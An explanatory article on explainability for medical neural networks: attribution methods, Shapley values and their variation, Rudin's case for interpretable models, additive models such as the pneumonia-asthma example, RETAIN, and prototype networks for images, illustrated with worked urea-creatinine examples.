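# General and inherently interpretable explanations for deep learning in medicine

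## What explanations of medical neural networks are, and what makes them vary

A medical neural network is a program that takes data about a patient, such as laboratory values, diagnosis codes or scan pixels, and computes a prediction, such as the probability that the patient has a certain disease. Software of this general kind is now common. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

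An explanation of a medical neural network describes what in the data led to a prediction, or how the network uses the data in general. Explanations usually differ between two patients with the same disease, can differ between two visits by one patient, and can change when developers retrain the network on the same data. Some researchers regard this variation as a defect and want explanations that hold for the disease as a whole, or for every good model of it. Whether that demand is reasonable depends on the sources of the variation, most of which appear even in a model with only two inputs.

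### From a record or a scan to a score

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns every negative sum into zero). The results go to the next layer, and the last layer outputs the score. For a health record, the first layer receives one number per item, such as an age, a blood value, or a 1 or 0 for each diagnosis code. For a scan, it receives the brightness of each pixel after software has resized the image and standardised the values.

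To train a network, developers start with random weights and feed in records of past patients whose outcomes they know. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Starting from different random weights usually produces different final weights.

A trained neural network has too many weights for anyone to understand it by reading them directly. In *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict cognitive test scores from brain scans. The network is small by current standards, but it takes in 39,800 numbers per patient and passes them to 256 units, so its first layer alone has about ten million weights.

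This opacity matters because a network can be accurate for the wrong reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, describes networks that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays by recognizing the drains that doctors insert to treat them. Such a network does well in testing but fails on patients who have no drain yet, who are the ones a detector would be useful for.

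### Kinds of explanation

The most common explanation is an attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) denotes a network's inputs as x₁ to x_N, its output as S, and the corresponding attributions as R₁ to R_N. For a health record, the attributions are usually shown as a bar chart or a ranking. For an image, they are shown as a saliency map, also called a heatmap, in which colour marks the regions that influenced the prediction. An early method for making these maps computes the size of the derivative |∂S/∂xᵢ| for each pixel, which measures how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods in radiology, computes derivatives only back to the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that passes small filters over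 the image), so its maps are coarse and can show a warm-coloured patch over a nodule but no finer detail.

An attribution for one patient's prediction is a local explanation, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all patients. Explanations also differ in their source. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure run on an opaque model after training, as with Grad-CAM and the Shapley method described below. An inherently interpretable model needs no second procedure because its computation is itself the explanation. *Survey of Explainable AI Techniques in Healthcare* (Chaddad, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives linear regression as the standard case.

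Post-hoc explanations can lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Durak and colleagues contrast this with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation fits what a clinician expects. A heatmap centred on the tumour is plausible, but it may have little to do with the network's computation, and a radiologist cannot tell this from the image. Explanations also vary in stability, which is how far they stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed that fixed the starting weights. A perfectly faithful explanation can still be unstable, because it describes only one of several models that training could have produced.

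### Two lab values and two models

Take two blood tests, urea and creatinine. Both measure waste products that the kidneys clear, so they tend to rise and fall together. Standardise them, so that 0 is the average patient and 1 is one standard deviation above average, and write u for urea and c for creatinine. Suppose that two teams have each fitted a simple linear risk score:

- Model A: 1.5u + 0.5c
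- Model B: 0.5u + 1.5c

For linear models, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) defines an input's global attribution as its weight, and its local attribution as that weight times the patient's value. Here is the same patient at two visits, with the local attributions in brackets, starting with urea.

| | Visit 1: u = 1, c = 1 | Visit 2: u = 0.2, c = 1 |
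|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 (1.5, 0.5) | 0.8 (0.3, 0.5) |
| Model B | 2.0 (0.5, 1.5) | 1.6 (0.1, 1.5) |

At visit 1 the two models predict the same risk for different reasons. A clinician using model A would read that urea was the main factor, while one using model B would read that it was creatinine. Both explanations are correct in that each reports exactly what its model computed.

By visit 2, the patient's urea has fallen almost to average. Because of this change, creatinine is now the top factor in Model A's explanation, although the model's rule is exactly the same. Someone who compared the two printouts without seeing the weights could easily conclude that the model's rule for kidney disease had changed.

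Two such different models can both perform well in testing because of collinearity, the strong correlation between the inputs. The predictions of A and B differ by exactly u − c, which is close to zero for most patients. If the correlation is 0.8, that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.63, compared with about 1.92 for the scores themselves. To distinguish the models with any confidence, a test set would need a fair number of patients like the one at visit 2, whose two values differ substantially.

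Unlike this example, a real network has no single weight per input. For example, one unit in a network might compute u + c − 1.5 and return zero whenever that sum is negative. At visit 1 the unit is active, so a small rise in urea would raise its output by the same amount. At visit 2 the sum is −0.3, so the unit returns zero and a small rise in urea would not change its output. Local attributions in a network can therefore change both because the patient's values change and because the effect of each value changes.

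### How Shapley values share out a prediction

Weight times value will not work for a network, which is why most researchers who explain predictions from records turn to the Shapley value. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work: each employee's due is the extra profit that he or she brings, averaged over the groups of colleagues who might already be there. In a medical model the inputs are the employees and the prediction is the profit. The formula for input i is

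φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result equal to an average over all orders in which the inputs could arrive.

For model A at visit 1, let an absent input take its average value, 0. The output is then 0 with neither input present, 1.5 with urea alone, 0.5 with creatinine alone and 2.0 with both. Urea adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The same calculation gives creatinine 0.5. For a linear model, each Shapley value is just the weight times the input's value. The method also works for models without this shortcut, and SHAP, the popular software for it, can handle a neural network as readily as a regression.

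Letting an absent input take its average value involves a choice. A network cannot run without some value for urea, and the formula does not specify which value to use when urea is absent.

### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation is the patient's data. Model A's top factor changed between visits for this reason, and Bhat and colleagues found that explanations of repeat brain scans changed between visits even with the network's weights held fixed. Whether such a change is informative depends on whether the input changed because the disease did, or because of a meal, a different scanner or measurement error.

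Explanations also vary with the trained model. A and B stand for two teams here, but they could equally be two training runs by one team. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial Order in Chaos* that retraining alone can yield a different explanation of the same decision. Explanations also depend on the type of model. *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods* (2023) compared five models with accuracy close to 0.84 and obtained a different SHAP ranking from each, because each handles correlated inputs differently.

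An explanation also depends on the method used and its settings. Methods define importance differently, so they can give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Grad-CAM uses derivatives, while LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's data, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a small linear model to the results. Durak and colleagues consider the case where one method highlights a mass in the lung and another highlights the edge of the image. They warn clinicians against picking the map that matches their intuition, because doing so would only confirm what they already believe.

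Even within a single method, attributions depend heavily on the baseline, the value that stands in for an absent input. For model A at visit 1, if the baseline is the typical patient of a kidney clinic (u = 1, c = 0) instead of the general average, the attributions change from (1.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). Urea's attribution falls to 0 because this patient's urea is ordinary for that clinic. The two baselines give different comparisons, and if a chart omits the baseline, the reader has to guess which comparison it shows. Sometimes the baseline is just an accident of how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues show a linear model in which the attribution for a man's gender is 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, even though the predictions are identical.

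Correlation between inputs makes the choice harder. When urea is "absent" but creatinine is known to be high, the software can fill in either an average urea or the high urea that such a patient would probably have. Chen and colleagues call the results marginal and conditional Shapley values respectively. With a correlation of 0.8 (and assuming that one value predicts the other linearly), the conditional version changes model A's attributions at visit 1 from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.9), and model B's from (0.5, 1.5) to (0.9, 1.1), which removes most of the disagreement between the models. However, the conditional version can also credit an input that the model ignores. For a model that computes 2u and does not use creatinine, it still gives creatinine 0.8 of the 2.0. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the choice as a tension between being true to the model and being true to the data,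 and treats Shapley values as a family of definitions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) had already argued that the assumed distribution of the inputs changes attributions in kind as well as in amount.

Random sampling is the least defensible source of variation, since it reflects nothing about the patient or the model. An exact Shapley value needs the model's output for every subset of inputs. The number of subsets grows from four for two inputs to over a billion for thirty lab values, so the software works from samples. It also fills in absent values from a limited set of other patients, often about 100, and a new run may draw a different set. The choice of these background patients matters even in the toy example, where model A's attributions at visit 2 are 0.3 for urea and 0.5 for creatinine. With a fresh random background of 100 patients each time, the urea attribution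 moves by about 0.15 either way, and roughly one run in 25 would rank urea above creatinine again.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found much larger effects in practice. They ran SHAP repeatedly on several tabular datasets, including one on diabetes, and varied the random seed for the explanation separately from the seed for training. In their leading example, two runs of SHAP on the same high-confidence loan refusal by a network shared none of their top three factors. On the large datasets, randomness in the explanation software generally caused more disagreement than retraining did, while on the small ones it caused less.

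A larger background sample reduces this noise, so the runs agree better, and it takes only more computing time. More computing does not remove the differences caused by the choice of background. Hwang and colleagues point out that the background is part of what the method estimates, so two different backgrounds define two different quantities.

### Model-agnostic and model-independent

"Model-agnostic" and "model-independent" sound alike but mean different things. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it needs only the inputs and outputs. A model-independent explanation stays the same across all models that predict about equally well. SHAP in its general form is model-agnostic, but its explanations are not model-independent, because at visit 1 it returns (1.5, 0.5) for model A and (0.5, 1.5) for model B.

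The literature uses the term "model-dependent" in two senses. Jin and colleagues call a method model-dependent if it relies on the network's internal structure and model-independent if it does not, and they list SHAP as independent. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) calls SHAP model-agnostic and, a few lines later, model-dependent. Both descriptions are correct because "model-agnostic" refers to the procedure and "model-dependent" to its output.

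In a medical example, Salih and colleagues trained four models to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from people who had not, using ten variables from 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The models were similarly accurate, and SHAP ranked much the same variables highest in each. The ranks of other variables differed widely. Body mass index came last in two models, seventh in another and third in the fourth. LIME, which is also model-agnostic, was less consistent for the one participant they show. Alcohol consumption pointed towards a heart attack in two models and away from it in the other two. The sample was small and none of the models was a neural network, so the example shows that explanations can vary between models, but not how much they vary in deep learning.

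The original argument for model-agnostic methods never promised that different models would receive the same explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wanted developers to be free to use the most accurate model, replace it later without retraining users, and compare rival models through the same kind of chart. In their earlier tests, people without expertise could pick the better of two text classifiers by looking at the explanations, which is possible only if the explanations differ between classifiers.

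### What a general explanation would look like

"General" can mean two things. One is that an explanation is patient-independent, meaning that it describes the prediction rule in a way that holds for every patient. Model A's two weights are such an explanation, because one more unit of urea adds 1.5 to the score and one more unit of creatinine adds 0.5, at either visit and for any other patient. In a network, the effect of an input varies from patient to patient, so the equivalent would have to be a curve or a surface, such as risk plotted against age.

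An average of local attributions is weaker than a global explanation, though people often present it as one. Over the two visits, model A's average attributions are 0.9 for urea and 0.5 for creatinine. In a clinic where nine patients in ten resembled visit 2 and the tenth resembled visit 1, creatinine would rank first, with an average of 0.5 compared with 0.42 for urea. The average describes the model on a particular group of patients, so it can change when the group does.

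A model-independent explanation must still hold when B replaces A. More generally, it must hold for every model in the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose error on the data stays below a chosen limit. Laberge and colleagues propose keeping only statements that are true of every model in the set. In both A and B, each input raises the risk, and a patient whose urea and creatinine both rise by one unit gains 2 points, so these statements can stay. A and B differ on which input matters more, so that claim must be dropped, even though a clinician would probably ask about it first.

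The statements that hold in every model also depend on how many models we include. A third model, 2.5u − 0.5c, differs from A by exactly as much as B does, so it would predict as well as B if A were the true rule. If we include it, "creatinine raises the risk" no longer holds in every model, and only the 2 points for a joint rise remain. A stricter limit on error would keep more statements, but the data do not determine that limit, so someone has to choose it.

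Model A is inherently interpretable, and its weights are the same for every patient, but they depend on the model. An explanation therefore has three separate properties: whether it is built into the model, whether it is the same for all patients and whether it is the same for all models. The usual classifications make this easy to miss. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods as intrinsic or post-hoc, model-specific or model-agnostic, and local or global. These distinctions are useful, but a pathologist cannot use them to determine whether an equally good model would have had the same explanation.

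### Four responses

Researchers who accept these points still disagree about what to do. Some would build the explanation into the model, so that readers can at least see its rule directly. Durak and colleagues see a strong argument for this when such a model performs as well as an opaque one. Others would keep the opaque network and generalise its explanations, either across patients or, like Laberge and colleagues, across all models that perform well.

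A third group thinks explanations ought to be patient-specific, because patients differ and are treated individually. Bhat and colleagues note that researchers often propose individual attributions as biomarkers, which would make little sense if everyone's were the same. The last group would trust a network if trials validated it, much as doctors trust some drugs whose mechanism they do not know. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 cancer experts that took roughly this view of AI-based biomarkers, rating performance and generalisability as essential and explainability as only recommended. Such evidence is still scarce. Of the 1,357 devices in Lunde's count, three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

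## The case for building the explanation into the model, and how it is done for patient records

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known argument for building explanations into models. She argues that people who make high-stakes decisions in courts, banks and hospitals should use models they can read instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. Patient records suit this approach because most of the inputs already mean something to a clinician. Researchers have built several kinds of readable model for records, which differ in how much of the explanation is the same for every patient.

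### Why a separate explanation is sometimes wrong

Rudin discusses a common procedure in which developers train an opaque model and then fit a simpler, readable model to imitate it. If the imitation reproduced the original's computation for every patient, a hospital could use it and discard the original. If it does not, it misdescribes the original for some patients, and a clinician reading one explanation cannot tell whether this patient is among them. In Rudin's example, the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. A clinician therefore has no good reason to trust any particular explanation or, Rudin adds, the original model.

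Even perfect agreement on the predictions would not be enough, since the two models could use different inputs. In the kidney example, the scores of models A (1.5u + 0.5c) and B (0.5u + 1.5c) correlate at about 0.95 when urea and creatinine correlate at 0.8. An analyst who fitted B as an explanation of A would see a close match and report that A relies mainly on creatinine, when it relies mainly on urea.

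Rudin describes a real dispute of this type over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS appears to be non-linear, so the linear model may have used race to make up for effects of age and criminal history that it could not capture.

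Heatmaps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network uses but leave out how it uses them. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence that it is a husky and the other marking the evidence that it is a flute, and they look almost the same.

Rudin's argument is strongest against imitation models and weaker against partial statements, which can be true without being complete. If a developer has checked that a higher urea value would raise this patient's score, that statement is correct even though it omits most of what the network does. A Shapley value is also correct by its own definition if the software computes it exactly. Part of Rudin's argument still applies in these cases, because clinicians cannot see what the explanation omits. They may also know things that are not in the record, and an opaque model makes it hard to judge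 how much that knowledge should change the predicted risk.

Rudin's conclusion also depends on readable models being accurate enough, because patients would be harmed if they predicted much worse. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth where the data are structured and the inputs meaningful, and argues that interpreting a model can even help people improve it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

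On this basis Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require developers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Rudin concedes that readable models take more computing and more expert time, and that many organisations lack staff who can build them. Readability alone would also leave the explanation dependent on the trained model, as it is for A and B.

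### Simple models and hybrids

Rudin gives no general definition of an interpretable model. Its developers have usually constrained its form, for example by allowing only a few inputs or by forcing the predicted risk to rise with age. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical study of medical machine learning, Grote (2023) distinguishes two versions of interpretability by design. The strong version uses a simple model throughout, such as a regression or a decision tree. The moderate version combines a deep network with parts that people can interpret.

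Grote prefers the moderate version. Most of the breakthroughs in medical AI have come from deep networks, especially for images, and a regression is unlikely to match them there. He judges a model by whether it will still work in another hospital and whether it helps clinicians decide well, so he would accept somewhat lower benchmark accuracy for a model whose behaviour is known and stable. He also doubts that there is a sharp distinction between built-in and post-hoc explanations. He questions whether a map of important regions that developers build into a network's last layers is any more faithful than one they add afterwards.

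The strong version has better prospects with patient records than with images. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (Suttaket, Vardhan and Kok, 2024) points out that a blood test such as HbA1c, a standard marker for diabetes, has decades of clinical research behind it. A deep network's main strength is constructing useful features from raw data, and with records much of that work is done before training begins.

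### Additive models

An additive model is more flexible than a linear regression and almost as easy to read. It computes

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where b is a constant and each fᵢ is a function of one input, so that a developer can plot it as a curve. In a linear regression all the curves are straight lines. To predict a probability, the model passes the sum through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ).

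Take an additive model for the kidney patient with b = −2. Let the creatinine curve be the straight line 0.8c. Let the urea curve be flat at −0.4 until u reaches 0.5, and then rise by 2 points per unit. At the patient's two visits the model computes:

| | Visit 1: u = 1, c = 1 | Visit 2: u = 0.2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Urea, read off its curve | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Creatinine, read off its curve | +0.8 | +0.8 |
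| Sum | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Predicted risk | 35% | 17% |

The contributions change between the visits even though the curves stay the same. A clinician can see on the urea curve that the patient has moved from the rising part to the flat part, and that any other patient with the same urea value would get the same −0.4. The curve is therefore a general rule that produces a separate explanation for each patient.

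These contributions are also Shapley values. Developers normally shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and add the difference to b. SHAP fills in an absent input with values from all the training patients, so after this shift the input adds zero on average. Including urea therefore changes the sum by the height of its curve, whichever inputs are already present. This means the SHAP values for an additive model can be read from its graphs, without the noise of random sampling.

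The drawback is that the effect of one input can never depend on another. The earlier network unit based on u + c − 1.5 cannot be written as the sum of a urea curve and a creatinine curve, because a rise in urea matters there only if creatinine is high enough. To allow for such effects, developers can add terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of inputs and plot each as a heat map (here a chart with one input on each axis). Like the single-input curves, these charts are the same for every patient, but the model does not determine how to divide a pair's contribution between its two inputs.

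A model can also use the same curves to predict several diseases. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explains that all of a model's outputs can share one set of curves, with each output having its own weight for every curve.

### The asthma curve

The standard example of what such plots can reveal comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015). It begins in the mid-1990s, when a large US project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, although the size of their lead depended on the dataset and the measure. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997) compared eight methods, including neural networks and logistic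 regression, and found that their error rates differed by less than 1%.

Another method in the project produced explicit rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients overall. A tool that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients with asthma, who had been surviving because they were admitted.

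The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma input. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not find out what other patterns like it the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but a developer could correct it by changing one weight.

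Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted an additive model that also included terms for pairs of inputs. They first fitted the best model without pairs, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each explained, and used cross-validation to decide how many of the top pairs to keep. They kept ten, so the full model can be shown in 56 plots, one for each input and each pair. One of the plots again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. A developer can delete that term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other 55.

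The plots also confirmed the earlier worry about undiscovered patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. However, a plot doesn't show the reason for its shape, so someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma has to notice that it looks odd. Editing is also limited when inputs overlap. Wheezing is another of the 46 inputs, and its term may still contain part of the asthma pattern after a developer corrects the asthma term.

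### Neural additive models

Caruana and colleagues built their curves from many small decision trees. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced the trees with neural networks, one for each input, and trained them together. Each network is as opaque inside as any other, but it has only one input and one output, so a plot of its output against its input shows everything it can contribute to a prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the plots an exact description of the model, whereas a post-hoc method would approximate it.

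Ordinary networks were poor at drawing such curves because they tend to smooth out sudden jumps, and medical data contain real jumps. Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit that multiplies its input by eʷ instead of w, so a modest change in w produces a very steep slope. This makes jumps easier to learn but also makes noise easier to fit, so they had to combine the units with strong measures against overfitting.

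They used the method to predict death from intensive care records and discussed the curves with doctors. Most curves matched medical knowledge; for example, risk rose with age, and fastest after 80. But the curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood had a dip at exactly 332. Most patients had never had this measurement, so the software had filled in the average, 332. The dip therefore marked patients whose doctors had seen no reason to order the test. An attribution for a single patient would have shown only that a value of 332 lowered the risk.

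The model also predicted lower risk for patients with AIDS, which resembles the asthma pattern. The doctors thought this was probably correct, since AIDS is one of the more treatable reasons for being in intensive care. The two models have different uses. The intensive care model compares patients who are all receiving intensive care already. The pneumonia model was supposed to be used to decide who would be admitted, and a patient sent home because of its prediction would have lost the treatment that made the prediction true. Agarwal and colleagues warn more generally that the curves are not causal, so a curve for blood pressure does not predict what would happen if a doctor lowered it.

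A neural additive model's explanation is built in and the same for every patient, but it still depends on the training run. When inputs are correlated, as urea and creatinine are, training can shift a contribution from one curve to another. Agarwal and colleagues counter this by randomly switching off whole inputs during training, which spreads the contribution across the curves for the correlated inputs. They also train many copies of the model and plot all their curves together, so readers can see where the copies differ. The stability and accuracy of such models in wider tests are discussed later.

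### RETAIN

An additive model needs a fixed list of inputs, whereas a patient record is a sequence of visits of any length. Developers can summarise the record first, for example by counting how often each diagnosis code occurs, but the summary loses the order of events. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a network that keeps the order and still divides its prediction into one contribution for each code at each visit. It works in five steps:

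1. Every diagnosis, drug and procedure code has a stored vector (a short list of numbers) that training has fixed. For each visit j, the network adds up the vectors of that visit's codes to get vⱼ.
2. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and carries information along, goes through the visits from the latest to the earliest and gives each one a weight αⱼ. These weights are the visit-level attention. They are positive and add up to 1.
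3. Another recurrent network reads the visits in the same order and gives each one a vector βⱼ, with entries between −1 and 1. This is the variable-level attention, which shrinks or reverses individual entries of vⱼ.
4. The network adds up the weighted visits: c = Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.
5. A logistic regression with weights W turns c into the probability of disease.

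Once α and β are in place, the rest is multiplication and addition up to the final logistic function. The score therefore splits exactly into parts, and the contribution of code k at visit j is

ω = αⱼ · W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) · xⱼₖ

where eₖ is the code's stored vector and xⱼₖ is 1 if the code occurs at that visit and 0 otherwise.

The vectors eₖ, the weights W and the two recurrent networks are the same for every patient, but the networks compute new values of α and β from the patient's visits each time the model makes a prediction. Suppose, for simplicity, that every vector has a single entry, that the code for an irregular heartbeat has e = 2, and that W = 1. In March, a patient's only visit with this code might receive α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so the code contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6. By June, after three more visits, the March visit might receive α = 0.2 with β unchanged, so the contribution falls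 to 0.2. The model's built-in explanation therefore varies between patients, and from one visit to the next for the same patient.

Choi and colleagues trained RETAIN to predict heart failure from 18 months of records, and it was about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network. In one example, a patient had skin problems at first and later developed an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure, with the recent heart codes contributing most and the skin codes almost nothing. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart problems came first, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. An additive model that counted codes would have predicted the same risk for both orders.

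They then added two drugs for the irregular heartbeat to the record. The drugs had negative contributions, and the risk fell to 21.7%. But the contributions of the irregular heartbeat and the valve disease at the last visit also shrank, although those entries had not changed. The formula treats α and β as fixed, but in the model they depend on the whole record. So ω correctly gives a code's share of this score, but it does not show a clinician how the score would change without the code. To work that out, the clinician would have to understand the recurrent networks that produce α and β, which are opaque. Researchers dispute whether attention weights count as explanations at all. Choi and colleagues also take the lower score to suggest that proper medication can reduce the patient's risk, but a prediction model cannot show this.

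RETAIN processes visits in reverse order, like a doctor who looks at the most recent ones first, and this resemblance was part of its appeal. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapted the model to forecast blood glucose in people with diabetes and found no benefit from the reverse order. At least for that task, a component's resemblance to clinical habits is therefore weak evidence that it matters.

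### Newer designs for records

Suttaket and colleagues object that RETAIN marks important items along a patient's history without showing which of them belong together. Their alternative, rational logistic regression, learns patterns that consist of steps in a fixed order. Each step is a logistic regression on the patient's data at one point in time. For a pattern with two steps and a record with two time points, the score is

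σ(w₀·x₁ + b₀) × σ(w₁·x₂ + b₁)

where σ is the logistic function, x₁ and x₂ are the patient's data at the two times, and the w's and b's are learned weights. A pattern can also wait between steps, and waiting has a learned score of its own. If a patient's first hour fits step one with a score of 0.9, the second hour counts as waiting with 0.95, and the third fits step two with 0.8, the pattern scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.68. When a record fits the pattern in several ways, the model takes the highest score. A small neural network then combines the scores of all patterns into a prediction.

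The weights in the patterns and in the final network are the same for every patient, and only the scores and the times of the steps differ. For one patient who died in intensive care, the most influential pattern began at hour 376, with a score of 4 on the Glasgow Coma Scale (which measures consciousness from 3 to 15), and ended at hour 398, with a total of 3 and the lowest possible marks for speech and movement. Across all patients in the same task, the most influential pattern was low blood pressure followed by a low heart rate and slow breathing. This comes close to a general statement about dying patients that also explains individual cases. The model outperformed RETAIN on all four tasks that Suttaket and colleagues tried.

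It is less readable than these examples suggest. The intensive care model has 90 patterns, and in the diabetes data each time point has 57,153 values, so a single step has tens of thousands of weights. Suttaket and colleagues display only the inputs that account for most of a step's score. To find the most influential pattern, they set each pattern's score to zero in turn and measure how much the final network's output changes. This is post-hoc attribution applied to a model whose patterns are built in, so Grote's doubt about the boundary between post-hoc and built-in explanations applies here.

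Mixtures of experts instead put the patient-specific part in the weights given to several networks, called experts. Park, Ding and Guo (2026), in *Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts*, predicted muscle rigidity after a stroke from 129,401 hospital admissions. In one version, they split each record into five groups, such as diagnoses and procedures, and trained a separate small expert on each. Two further experts see all the groups. One captures information that the groups share, and the other captures information that arises only from their combination. A weighting network then computes how much each expert counts for the patient at hand. This network and the experts are the same for all patients.

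Such an explanation is coarse, because it might show that the diagnoses received a weight of 0.3 for this patient, but the expert that processes the diagnoses is itself opaque. On average, the model gave substantial weight to the two experts that take all the groups as input, yet when Park and colleagues trained versions without those two experts, the predictions were not significantly worse. They therefore interpret the weights as showing how the model distributes work among its experts, not as clinical evidence about stroke.

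*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) applies the same idea to additive models and lets developers choose how general the explanation will be. Several small networks each learn a curve for the same input, and the model mixes these curves according to the patient's other inputs. During training, a penalty λ discourages the curves for one input from differing. If λ is very large, the curves coincide and the result is an ordinary additive model, with one curve per input for all patients. If λ is small, the same urea value can contribute differently to two patients' predictions because the rest of their records differ.

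## Networks for medical images that explain by prototypes, concepts or aligned weights

Additive models suit patient records because each input means the same thing for every patient. Creatinine, for example, is the same substance in everyone, so a curve for it is worth plotting. A pixel has no fixed meaning. If a technician positions the breast a centimetre higher, the tumour falls on different pixels, so a curve for the pixel in row 80, column 112 would apply to tumour in one mammogram and to healthy tissue in the next.

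Even with perfectly aligned images, an additive model could not detect a simple edge. Two neighbouring pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), have an edge between them if they differ. The two possible edges score f₁(0) + f₂(1) and f₁(1) + f₂(0), and the two plain patches score f₁(0) + f₂(0) and f₁(1) + f₂(1). Both pairs of scores have the same total for any f₁ and f₂, so the model can never score both edges above both plain patches. Terms for pairs of pixels would fix this, but a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 1.26 billion pairs.

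Developers who want built-in explanations for images therefore place them above the level of pixels. In prototype networks and concept bottlenecks, an opaque network first converts the pixels into more meaningful features, and people can follow only the steps after that. This is Grote's moderate version of interpretability by design. B-cos networks instead change the computation in every layer.

### Prototype networks

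Radiologists often judge a suspicious mass by comparing it with typical cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed a network called ProtoPNet that classifies images through comparisons of this kind. They tested it on photographs of birds and cars, where it works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a coarse grid. For the birds, the grid has 7 × 7 cells, and each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers describing one patch of the image.
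2. The network stores a set of prototypes, each a list of the same length. It computes the squared distance d between every prototype and every cell.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)], where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. With ε = 0.0001, a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4 and a distance of 10 gives 0.1.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity anywhere in the grid.
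5. It multiplies these similarities by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing.

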